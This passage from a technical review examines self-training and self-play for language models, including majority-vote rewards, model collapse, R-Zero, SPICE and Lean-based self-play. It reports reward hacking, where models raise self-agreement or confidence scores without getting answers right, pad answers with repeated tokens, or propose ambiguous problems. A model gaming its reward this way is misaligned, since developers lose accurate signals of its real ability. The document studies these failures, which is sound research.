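The outcome is worse when the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, and 9 give the same wrong result while 7 give the right one. The wrong answers are the majority, so they score 1 and the right ones score 0, for an average of 0.5625. The group-relative method subtracts this average, which gives each wrong answer +0.44 and each right one −0.56. All 16 rewards are the opposite of what an answer key would give, so training makes the mistake more common.

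If 9 answers are right and 7 are wrong, all 16 rewards are correct and training helps. The numbers in the calculation are the same in both cases, so nothing in the reward shows which case applies.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains more votes each round. Checking answers with a tool can break the cycle, but the model then relies on an outside verifier. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer is not always the most frequent one, especially on complex problems. Voting is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where developers are also least likely to have an answer key.

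A developer could choose to trust only clear majorities. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the winning answer only when it meets a strict standard of agreement, and uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. A strict standard would reject a vote of 9 to 7, but it would still accept a vote of 15 to 1 for a mistake that the model makes consistently.

### Why the model's first preference wins

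He and colleagues analysed what happens when this training continues. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a KL penalty that holds the model near its current version. If an update goes all the way to the best solution for the current reward, it changes $p$ to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. If that factor is 2, the wrong answer in the example goes from 56% to 72%, 84% and 91% over the first three updates, and reaches 99.9% after ten.

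Real updates move $p$ only part of the way to 1. He and colleagues prove that $p$ still approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes at least some minimum progress. They call this sharpening, because the model concentrates on an answer it already preferred. Assuming that the same answer keeps winning is safe with large samples but less so with small ones. If the model in the example gave the right answer with probability 7/16 and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer would win about 22% of new votes with 16 samples each.

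The researchers checked the prediction on four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 answers at every step. On each problem, the answer that was most common at the start stayed most common throughout, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% after 50 steps.

The paper claims that all intrinsic rewards sharpen in this way, but He and colleagues fully prove it only for majority voting. They sketch a proof for most of the other rewards, and self-certainty doesn't meet the sketch's main condition. The theorem also treats each problem separately, so it can't predict how training on one problem affects the others.

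Researchers trained a model on each of 25 problems in turn, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

### The rise and fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that majority-vote training can end in reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Because this training rewards agreement among a model's own answers, a model that always gives the same answer to a problem gets a perfect score, even if the answer is wrong.

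He and colleagues studied this decline in more detail by training two versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version learned from the correct answers and the other from majority votes. On three sets of contest problems, the majority-vote version initially matched or beat the other. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell. They call this model collapse, although it happens within one training run instead of over successive generations.

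They then tried five intrinsic rewards and tuned each one separately. The rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common result | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A probable answer as a whole | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability | Probable tokens on average | Repetitive text |
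| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain the last three failures. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that bias, since both answers average −0.105. But padding the longer answer with 100 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, raises its average to −0.058. Scoring answers by low entropy favours padding for the same reason.

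Even with the most stable settings He et al. could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the problems. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their results include exceptions and support only a strong tendency in small models. Self-certainty held steady however many answers the model wrote per problem, although it improved little. A Qwen model that had trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 did not collapse during its run.

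### What determines the timing

He and colleagues attribute the timing of collapse to the model's prior, meaning how well its confidence matches correctness before this training begins. Under the same settings, the Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion by step 200. Larger models did not always last longer, since the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion one.

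Engineering choices also affected collapse, although the paper's abstract contrasts them with the prior. When the researchers split each batch into many tiny updates, training collapsed within 20 steps because the later updates used votes from an outdated version of the model. Generating more answers per problem also sped up collapse. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16, but with 8 or fewer the model lasted for a full pass over the data. A vote over more answers is a more reliable estimate of what the model prefers, but that also strengthens the push towards that preference.

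A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, but the penalty tested was very weak, with $\beta = 0.005$. By the formula above, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is then $e^{200}$, which hardly restrains the model. A strong penalty that ties the model to its original version, instead of to each new one, would limit sharpening. With a factor of 2, the wrong answer in the example could never rise above 72%. The same penalty would also limit how much the model could gain when its majority was right.

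### Why small datasets were safe

TTRL trained on 30 problems, and the size of the training set matters. He et al. repeated majority-vote training on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. The models stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Three repeated runs at each of these three sizes (32, 128 and 512) gave the same result. Test-time training on the 40 problems of another contest was also stable and improved accuracy on the AIME as well.

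Their explanation is that a model can memorise its preferred answers to a few dozen problems without changing much else, but with hundreds of problems it has to change its general behaviour to agree with itself on all of them. They found that the model's KL divergence from its starting point reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

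The researchers also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. Training reinforced those mistakes, yet accuracy on other contest problems still rose. The model can't have learned correct mathematics from labels that were nearly all wrong. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes the first gains from confidence training to better formatting of answers, which may also explain the gains here. If so, part of the early success of intrinsic rewards depends little on whether the most common answer is right.

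### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues also suggest a use for the collapse. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what an answer key would give, falls below 1%. Accuracy can fall that low only if the majority is wrong on nearly every problem and almost all the answers outside it are right, because a wrong answer outside the majority correctly scores zero. In the vote of 9 to 7 for a wrong result, for example, all 16 rewards are wrong.

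In a comparison of seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. How late a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the difference between its success rate with 256 attempts and with one. This measure could help a developer choose which model to train, because testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs.

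The correlation is based on only seven models. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so it may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. A developer would also need an answer key to see when the collapse happened, because reward accuracy, as He et al. define it, depends on correct answers. They write that the measure doesn't need correct answers, but this is true only of the training.

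### Theorems in favour of self-grading

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that error grows exponentially over generations of training unless there is enough real data, and that a model can prevent this by filtering its own output according to its confidence, even if all the training data is synthetic. For language models, the guarantee holds under specific conditions set out in the theory.

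This theorem is about preventing decline, which a model can avoid while keeping its old mistakes. A confidence filter removes mistakes only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The filter also depends only on the model, so by the data-processing inequality it adds no information about the world.

A separate theorem from some of the same researchers makes the standard of success explicit. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, use an answer's log-probability as its reward. They assume that the model class contains the best solution to each round's training objective. They also assume that the model's confidence in its favourite answer never falls below some minimum, and that this answer always leads the runner-up by a clear margin. Their main quantity is

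$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^{*})}\right]$$

where $y^{*}$ is the answer the model considers most probable. If the model gives its favourite answer a probability of one in four on every problem, $\kappa$ is 4. They show that a single round of training can fail when $\kappa$ is large, and that further rounds make the starting value matter less and less.

In the single-round theorem, however, "failure" means that the model gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer therefore counts as a success. So the theory describes the same sharpening that He and colleagues found, but when the most likely answer is wrong, it classifies the result as stability, where they would call it collapse.

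*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured how self-training affects a model's confidence. The researchers had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on its answers and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the 20% of test questions where the model was most confident, so a filter that relies on high confidence would keep more mistakes by the end. When the researchers trained only on the more confident half of the answers, the model became even more overconfident, although they ran that experiment only once.

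They also show that self-training doesn't have to sharpen a model. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the average change is zero, although random errors remain. Most of the sharpening in their experiment came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from excluding improbable tokens during sampling. In another single run with both causes removed, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed level. Intrinsic rewards can't be neutral in this way, because they favour confident or popular answers by design.

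### When checking is easier than solving

A model can also grade an answer by working through a check instead of relying on its confidence. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is 3 × 7 + 5. Finding it takes some search, but checking it only requires one multiplication, one addition, and confirming that each number appears exactly once.

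Two Qwen3 models were trained on 4,000 of these puzzles. After writing a solution, each model was prompted with the rules and judged whether the solution followed them, and that verdict became the reward. Both models became more accurate than they did with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and reward accuracy dropped, but reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to over 80%.

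This evidence is promising but preliminary, since it comes from small models and one kind of puzzle. The less-trained version of the smaller model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts. He and colleagues classify the method as an external reward, even though the model does the checking, because the rules of the puzzle determine the verdict. That is reasonable here, since the prompt states every rule and the model can do the arithmetic. Essays have no such list of rules, and many real problems fall somewhere between these puzzles and essays.

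Developers can also use outside material to improve a model's checking. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model sees the reference solution and another copy learns to judge answers as well as the first without seeing it. Using this verifier in training improved the model's answers, even when the verifier was no longer available. But the reference solutions supply the grounding, so the method reduces but doesn't remove the need for outside checks.

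The two sides therefore describe different conditions more than they contradict each other. Self-grading can keep a model stable, and can improve it where its preferences are mostly right or where it can check an answer more reliably than it can find one. It fails where the model is confidently wrong and its check repeats the mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers lack a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable, so a developer can't yet tell in advance which condition applies. The majority-vote reward climbs towards 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Testing the model on a modest set of problems with known answers would at least show when accuracy begins to fall.

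## Whether a model can keep setting itself useful problems

A developer who can check every answer perfectly still needs new problems. For a model to supply its own training data without limit, a proposer has to keep writing problems that are new, solvable and relevant. A solver learns little from a problem it has practised many times, and nothing from one it always or never gets right.

The problems also need to be relevant to what the model is meant to learn, which is easier to overlook. A proposer could ask for the seventh digit of the product of two ten-digit numbers. There are nearly $10^{20}$ such problems, a program can check every answer, and a language model will get some of them right. But training on them would mostly improve the model's long multiplication. This doesn't arise in Go, because a program may need to win from any position it reaches in play.

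### Why difficulty is a poor measure of usefulness

Most self-play systems for language models reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a higher reward the less often the solver gets a problem right, as long as the solver succeeds at least once. However, the solver may also fail because the problem is flawed. The wording may be ambiguous, the question may not match the document it came from, or the answer key may be wrong (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *INFUSER*).

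Rewarding a model for setting problems of a certain difficulty can also reward ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. The riddle "How many months have 28 days?" can be read so that the answer is 1 or 12. If the solver gives each answer half the time, its success rate is 50% whichever answer is in the key, and several systems treat that rate as ideal. A problem with a wrong key can score even higher under Absolute Zero's formula, which gives it 0.875 if the solver makes the same mistake as the key in one of eight attempts. Absolute Zero itself avoids wrong keys because a code interpreter computes the answers, but most subjects have no tool that can do this.

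Reinforcement learning can push a proposer toward confusing problems without any intent to deceive, because it makes whatever scores well more common, and a confusing problem is usually easier to write than a deep one.

### R-Zero: self-play without outside material

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without outside material at this stage of training. Their system uses no interpreter, no documents and no existing problems. They made two copies of one pre-trained model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn:

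1. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one 10 times. The proposer's reward is highest when exactly half of those answers agree with the most common one.
2. The newly trained proposer writes 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which between 3 and 7 of the 10 answers agree, and the most common answer becomes the answer key.
3. The solver trains on these problems with the group-relative method, and the cycle repeats.

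If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \frac{c}{B}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of problems in the batch and $c$ is the number with similar wording, including the problem itself. Without the last term, the proposer could earn a high reward by writing one good problem over and over. Removing it cut the solver's average on mathematics tests by 3.3 points.

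R-Zero worked well at first, raising the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on a public set of human-labelled problems gave 50.6, so R-Zero's own problems were nearly as good. With an untrained proposer, the solver reached only 45.0. Training the proposer therefore mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, where it contributed the least of the components tested.

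The improvement didn't last. The table shows further measurements of the same model, in which Google's Gemini judged whether the answer keys were correct.

| Round | Average on mathematics tests | Correct answer keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

More than four-fifths of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. Smaller models peaked sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, declined after one round. GPT-4o checked the answer keys for 200 problems per round and rated 79% correct in the first round and 63% in the third. The other judge's accuracy figures were different but also fell steeply.

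R-Zero's design helps explain the fall. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that divide the solver's answers, and the selection rule drops problems on which more than 7 of the 10 answers agree, where a majority vote is usually most reliable. The rule also drops problems with fewer than 3 matching answers, which removes some of the worst answer keys, but a vote won with 4 or 5 of the 10 answers can still easily be wrong. Huang and colleagues justify the proposer's reward with a theoretical result that a solver has most to learn when its success rate is 50%. But R-Zero counts an answer as a success when it matches the solver's own majority vote, so the result doesn't show that the solver has most to learn about answering correctly.

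Huang and colleagues think wrong answer keys only partly explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its keys were correct, whereas the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect a form of model collapse, in which the solver loses variety or amplifies its own biases. Their comparison shows that no single threshold applies to every model, but wrong keys could still be the main cause, because a smaller model may tolerate fewer of them. Training on the same problems with corrected keys would be a more direct test.

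It's also uncertain how much harder the problems became. One fixed version of the solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's problems but only 47% of the third round's. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the problems got harder, but the figure would also fall if more of them were ambiguous.

Keeping the proposer and solver separate helped. When one model did both jobs, its performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its answer keys were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

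### Filtering the problems instead of improving the reward

In self-play, an outside check can decide which problems enter the training set, and it can score the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse* to find out which matters more, using one Qwen3 model with four billion parameters as both proposer and solver.

The proposer writes a Python function and an input, along with its own prediction of the output. The solver then has to predict the output as well. When the filter is on, the system admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Each reward comes in a grounded version, which uses the interpreter's output, and an intrinsic version, which doesn't:

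- **Solver:** the grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the interpreter's output. The intrinsic reward is the share of the solver's 16 answers that agree with the one being scored.
- **Proposer:** the reward is one minus the solver's success rate. The grounded version counts an answer as a success if it matches the interpreter's output, and the intrinsic version if it matches the proposer's own prediction.

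Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible configurations. The starting model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on a second task in a much simpler language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
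| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the filter accounted for almost all of the gain in accuracy. When both rewards were intrinsic, accuracy was 0.67 with the filter and 0.007 without it. Keeping the filter and also grounding both rewards added only 0.04. The filter never gives the solver the right answer, so a very small amount of outside information had a large effect.

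Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself reached a point within about 200 steps where nearly all its answers to a problem matched and nearly all were wrong. He and colleagues had found the same sharpening on fixed sets of problems, but here the proposer could also change the problems.

The failure of the grounded reward is more surprising, since the solver was learning from the interpreter's real output. But a Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs. The recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, so even a perfect solver would often fail to match it. Without the filter, the proposer filled the training set with such programs, and the solver's score stopped being informative.

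The proposer's reward encouraged this, because the paper defines it as one minus the success rate, so a program whose output nobody can predict earns the maximum. Absolute Zero's formula gives such a program no reward. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without a filter, but they did not test that formula. It would still reward a program with two equally likely outputs, which would look like a problem of medium difficulty.

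Experiments in the simpler language show two separate causes of failure. The language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result, so the proposer can't write an unpredictable program. Solvers with a grounded reward therefore stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter, but solvers with an intrinsic reward still got much worse. This means that unpredictable programs are a problem specific to Python, while a solver's drift towards agreeing with itself doesn't depend on the language. The filter's benefits in the simpler language are less certain, because accuracy rose by only 0.07 to 0.10 on a test of only 150 items.

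Pu and colleagues also found that, on the unfiltered Python task, a solver with an intrinsic reward collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was grounded, which they call a paradox. They think a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. But elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, which conflicts with this explanation. In the simpler language, the solver with the grounded proposer also finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The faster collapse may be real, but the explanation needs more evidence.

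### How much a leaky filter matters

Real filters are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues tested what happens when bad programs are admitted. They kept both rewards intrinsic and gave each program that failed the check a fixed chance of being admitted anyway.

With a 5% chance of admission, accuracy on new problems barely fell, from 0.674 to 0.668. During training, however, the gap between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right widened from 0.16 to 0.44. The solver was already learning to agree on wrong answers, but this didn't yet show in its test accuracy. Accuracy on new problems was still 0.651 with a 20% chance of admission, but only 0.004 with a 40% chance. Even then, an average over several kinds of test stayed slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

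A 5% leak can make far more than 5% of the training problems bad. If a proposer writes 1,000 programs and 900 should fail the check, the leak admits about 45 of them alongside the 100 good ones, so nearly a third of the new problems are bad. If bad problems earn high rewards, the proposer also learns to write more of them. Pu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on fixed sets of problems, where a verifier could be wrong up to 15% of the time with little harm.

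Another run used the strict filter for 150 steps before switching to the 5% leak. By step 450 its accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for the run that kept the strict filter. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which a 5% leak from the start did almost no damage. Either the timing of the leak matters a lot or results vary considerably between runs, so the exact thresholds may not be reliable.

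The strict filter, which ensured that each problem had a definite answer, kept training stable but didn't keep the solver improving. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from problems already in the pool, and stopped improving after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute the plateau mainly to a shortage of problems at the right difficulty, because letting in invalid programs didn't help. They suggest adding problems from outside at intervals.

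### SPICE: taking problems from documents

A large collection of documents is one source of new ideas for problems. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a system developed at Meta, uses one model as both proposer and solver but gives the proposer a document that the solver can't see. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the document, and the solver must answer using what it already knows.

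Showing the proposer a document that the solver can't see lets it reliably know the answers to questions that the solver finds hard. This addresses a weakness of R-Zero, where the proposer can't reliably know those answers because it knows only what the solver knows.

Liu and colleagues give an example based on a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which is stated in the passage. Later, it generated a problem about an alien moon of the same diameter that orbits 374,000 km from its planet and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The solver had to find the distance to the star. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km. The passage's figure for the Sun's distance, 149.6 million km, serves as the answer.

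If the solver answers correctly with frequency $p$, its scores of 0 and 1 have a variance of $p(1-p)$, and a valid question earns the proposer

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(p(1-p) - 0.25\right)^2}{2 \times 0.01}\right)$$

The proposer's reward for a question is 1 when the solver is right half the time, about 0.82 at a success rate of one in four, 0.37 at one in eight and 0.04 at zero. A question with a badly formatted answer gets −0.1. The proposer therefore has less incentive than under Absolute Zero's formula to produce flawed questions that the solver rarely gets right, although an ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly would still get the full reward.

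Liu and colleagues used 20,000 documents, some on mathematics and others on general subjects. They tested four base models and also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on each. The table shows average scores on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with further training.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
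| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points and did best on all four models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the documents, because the systems also differ in their rewards and in the kinds of question they generate. To isolate it, Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model with and without documents. It scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them, so training without documents achieved about 60% of the improvement over the base model.

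The choice of reward mattered about as much. Liu and colleagues kept the documents but trained the proposer with other systems' rewards. The average was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's formula, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own. A proposer with 20,000 documents and a reward for difficulty alone therefore did no better than one with no documents and a more suitable reward.

The documents also affected what the model became good at. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents. A developer can therefore steer self-play by choosing what the proposer reads, which isn't possible with R-Zero.

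Liu and colleagues describe a corpus as a "near-inexhaustible" source of problems, but their experiment was too short to test this. Training ran for 640 steps with 128 documents each, so the proposer read each document about four times on average. The model was still improving when training ended.

A document is also a weaker check than a code interpreter. In the astronomy example, the answer appears in the passage, but no program confirms that the question leads to it. If the proposer reasons incorrectly, the solver loses points for a correct answer. Such mistakes probably become more common as questions depend more on reasoning and less on stated facts.

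### Rewarding a problem for what it teaches

Chen and colleagues try to measure usefulness directly. Their proposer also works from documents (textbook passages), but its reward depends on whether training on a question would improve the solver on a small set of target questions with known answers.

Retraining the solver for every question would cost too much, so they estimate the effect. Let $g$ be the direction in which the solver's parameters would have to move to improve on the target questions, and let $u$ be the direction in which training on the new question would move them. The question's score is approximately

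$$\cos(g, u) = \frac{g \cdot u}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

The score is close to 1 if training on the new question moves the solver in the desired direction, and negative if it moves the solver in the opposite direction. An ambiguous riddle may split the solver's answers evenly, but training on it is unlikely to make the solver better at physics, so the riddle should score near zero.

Chen and colleagues report that problems from an eight-billion-parameter proposer trained in this way improved a solver's mathematics and coding more than problems from a 32-billion-parameter proposer without this training. The solver never trains on the target questions, but the proposer's reward depends on them, so the developer must still choose which skills the model should learn and supply verified examples of them.

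### Self-play in formal mathematics

Formal mathematics avoids wrong answer keys because Lean accepts only valid proofs, so any remaining failure must come from the choice of problems.

Proving more theorems isn't enough by itself. Chen and Li represent mathematics as a network in which two theorems are linked if any prover would do about equally well on both. They show that the number of theorems a prover can handle grows exponentially with the rounds of self-play, provided that every finite group of theorems has enough links to theorems outside it. A network that keeps branching meets this condition, but a single long chain doesn't, because even a large group of neighbours on it has only two links to the rest.

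Exponential growth in a prover's set of theorems can still be useless, because the new theorems might all be slightly longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose measuring how many theorems lie within a few links of those the prover already has. If two provers have the same number of theorems, the one whose theorems are spread across more areas is better placed to prove new ones.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, dealt with this by selecting problems carefully. Their proposer (the "conjecturer") is given a proved theorem and writes a related one. It then trains on the theorems it wrote that the solver proved in at most a quarter of its attempts. A filter removes the 20% of these whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the theorem statement, since a long statement with a short proof is probably just complicated. The system also gives more weight to theorems that resemble the unproved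 statements in an existing collection, which keeps the proposer from concentrating on one branch of mathematics.

The solver eventually proved 28.5% of the statements in that collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method, which had no proposer. In a related experiment, Dong and Ma found that only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, which gave the solver few proofs to learn from, but it proved at least 47% of the proposer's theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports, however, that generated theorems tend to cluster around particular topics, even when the starting theorems are varied.

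### Self-guided self-play

Bailey and colleagues, including both developers of STP, looked at what happens when such a system runs for much longer. They started with 3,323 target problems in Lean and a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. Copies of it served as solver, conjecturer and guide. In each round:

1. The conjecturer sees each target that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes a related but easier problem.
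2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new problem on how closely it relates to its target and how clearly it is stated.

If the solver proves a new problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, and the guide's score is $g$, the conjecturer's reward is

$$r = (1 - s)\,g$$

The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Multiplying the two parts gives a hard problem little reward if it is irrelevant or badly stated.

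Without the guide, the conjecturer drifted towards convoluted theorems. Eventually, more than 80% of its conclusions joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of conclusions in the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. Such theorems can be hard without being interesting. The statement "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so a long list can hide one easy fact among irrelevant claims. The solver could prove many more of these problems than of those written under the guide, but it went on to prove fewer targets.

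To compare methods over the long run, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets the solver had proved so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of attempts, $R_0$ is the starting share, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint of the rise, and $B$ controls its steepness. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. With the full method, the ceiling was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

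The guide accounts for only a small part of that gain. Removing it lowered the fitted ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1%. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered much more. When they removed both the targets and the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although Lean still checked every proof and the conjecturer still produced difficult problems. This is the clearest evidence that correct answers and suitable difficulty are not enough to make a model's own problems useful for training.

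The seven-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the target problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. But the smaller model had trained on these same problems for about 200 rounds, or some 1,600 attempts at each, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The result therefore doesn't show that the smaller model became the better prover, but it does suggest that long self-play let it find proofs that would otherwise have required a much larger model.

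The solver can also make self-play fail. If its answers lose their variety, it tends to prove a given problem either every time or never. The conjecturer then gets no reward for most problems and can't learn. Training the solver with the group-relative method had this effect, and self-play then barely raised the fitted ceiling. Bailey and colleagues therefore trained the solver with the method that had done best without self-play.

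The method also relied on more human guidance than its name suggests. After a long trial run, the researchers read the problems it had produced, identified their flaws and revised the guide's instructions so that it would score such problems lower. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples created with GPT-4.1 mini so that it would format its scores correctly. The guide doesn't learn during self-play, so it might fail to detect a new kind of bad problem. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest targets to need a guide that learns which problems help.

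### What each system takes from outside

All these systems start from a pre-trained model, but they differ in what else they draw on.

| System | Source of ideas for problems | Source of correct answers | What keeps problems relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | The proposer | The solver's majority vote | An instruction to write competition mathematics |
| Absolute Zero | The proposer and its earlier problems | Python interpreter | No separate check |
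| "Survive or Collapse", both rewards intrinsic | The proposer and 32 starting problems | The solver's agreement with itself, on programs that passed the filter | No separate check |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | The proposer's reading of a document | The choice of documents |
| INFUSER | Textbook passages | The proposer's reading of a passage | A small set of target questions |
| STP | Proved theorems | Lean | Similarity to unproved statements |
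| Self-guided self-play | 3,323 target problems | Lean | The targets and a hand-tuned guide |

Zhao and colleagues presented Absolute Zero as self-play "without relying on external data", but the later systems mostly add outside material back. An interpreter or proof checker can keep the answers right, and documents can supply subjects the proposer wouldn't have generated. Neither determines which problems are worth solving, so developers have had to decide that themselves by choosing the documents, target questions or unproved theorems.

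Choosing targets for a model is much less work than writing every training problem by hand. In self-guided self-play, a few thousand targets supported more than six million attempts. The curve fitted to the results levels off with about two-thirds of the targets proved, and a solver that did prove them all would need someone to choose harder ones. In mathematics, people can choose from a long list of open problems. Targets are harder to write down for teaching a child or calming an angry customer, where success depends on how another person responds.

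## Whether skills learned through self-play carry over to people and the real world

A model can practise a task that depends on a person's response with a copy of itself playing that person. But the copy has learned the same habits, so a high score may mean that the model is good at the task, or only that the two copies share an arbitrary way of doing it.

### Why success with copies can mislead

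Suppose two strangers meet, and each either bows or offers a hand. They score 1 if they do the same thing and 0 if they don't.

| | Partner bows | Partner offers a hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Bow** | 1 | 0 |
| **Offer a hand** | 0 | 1 |

If a program bows with probability $p$, its average score with a copy of itself is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p$ happens to start at 0.6, bowing scores 0.6 on average and offering a hand scores 0.4, so training makes bowing more common until $p$ reaches 1 and the program gets full marks. If $p$ started at 0.4, the program would end up always offering a hand and would also get full marks.

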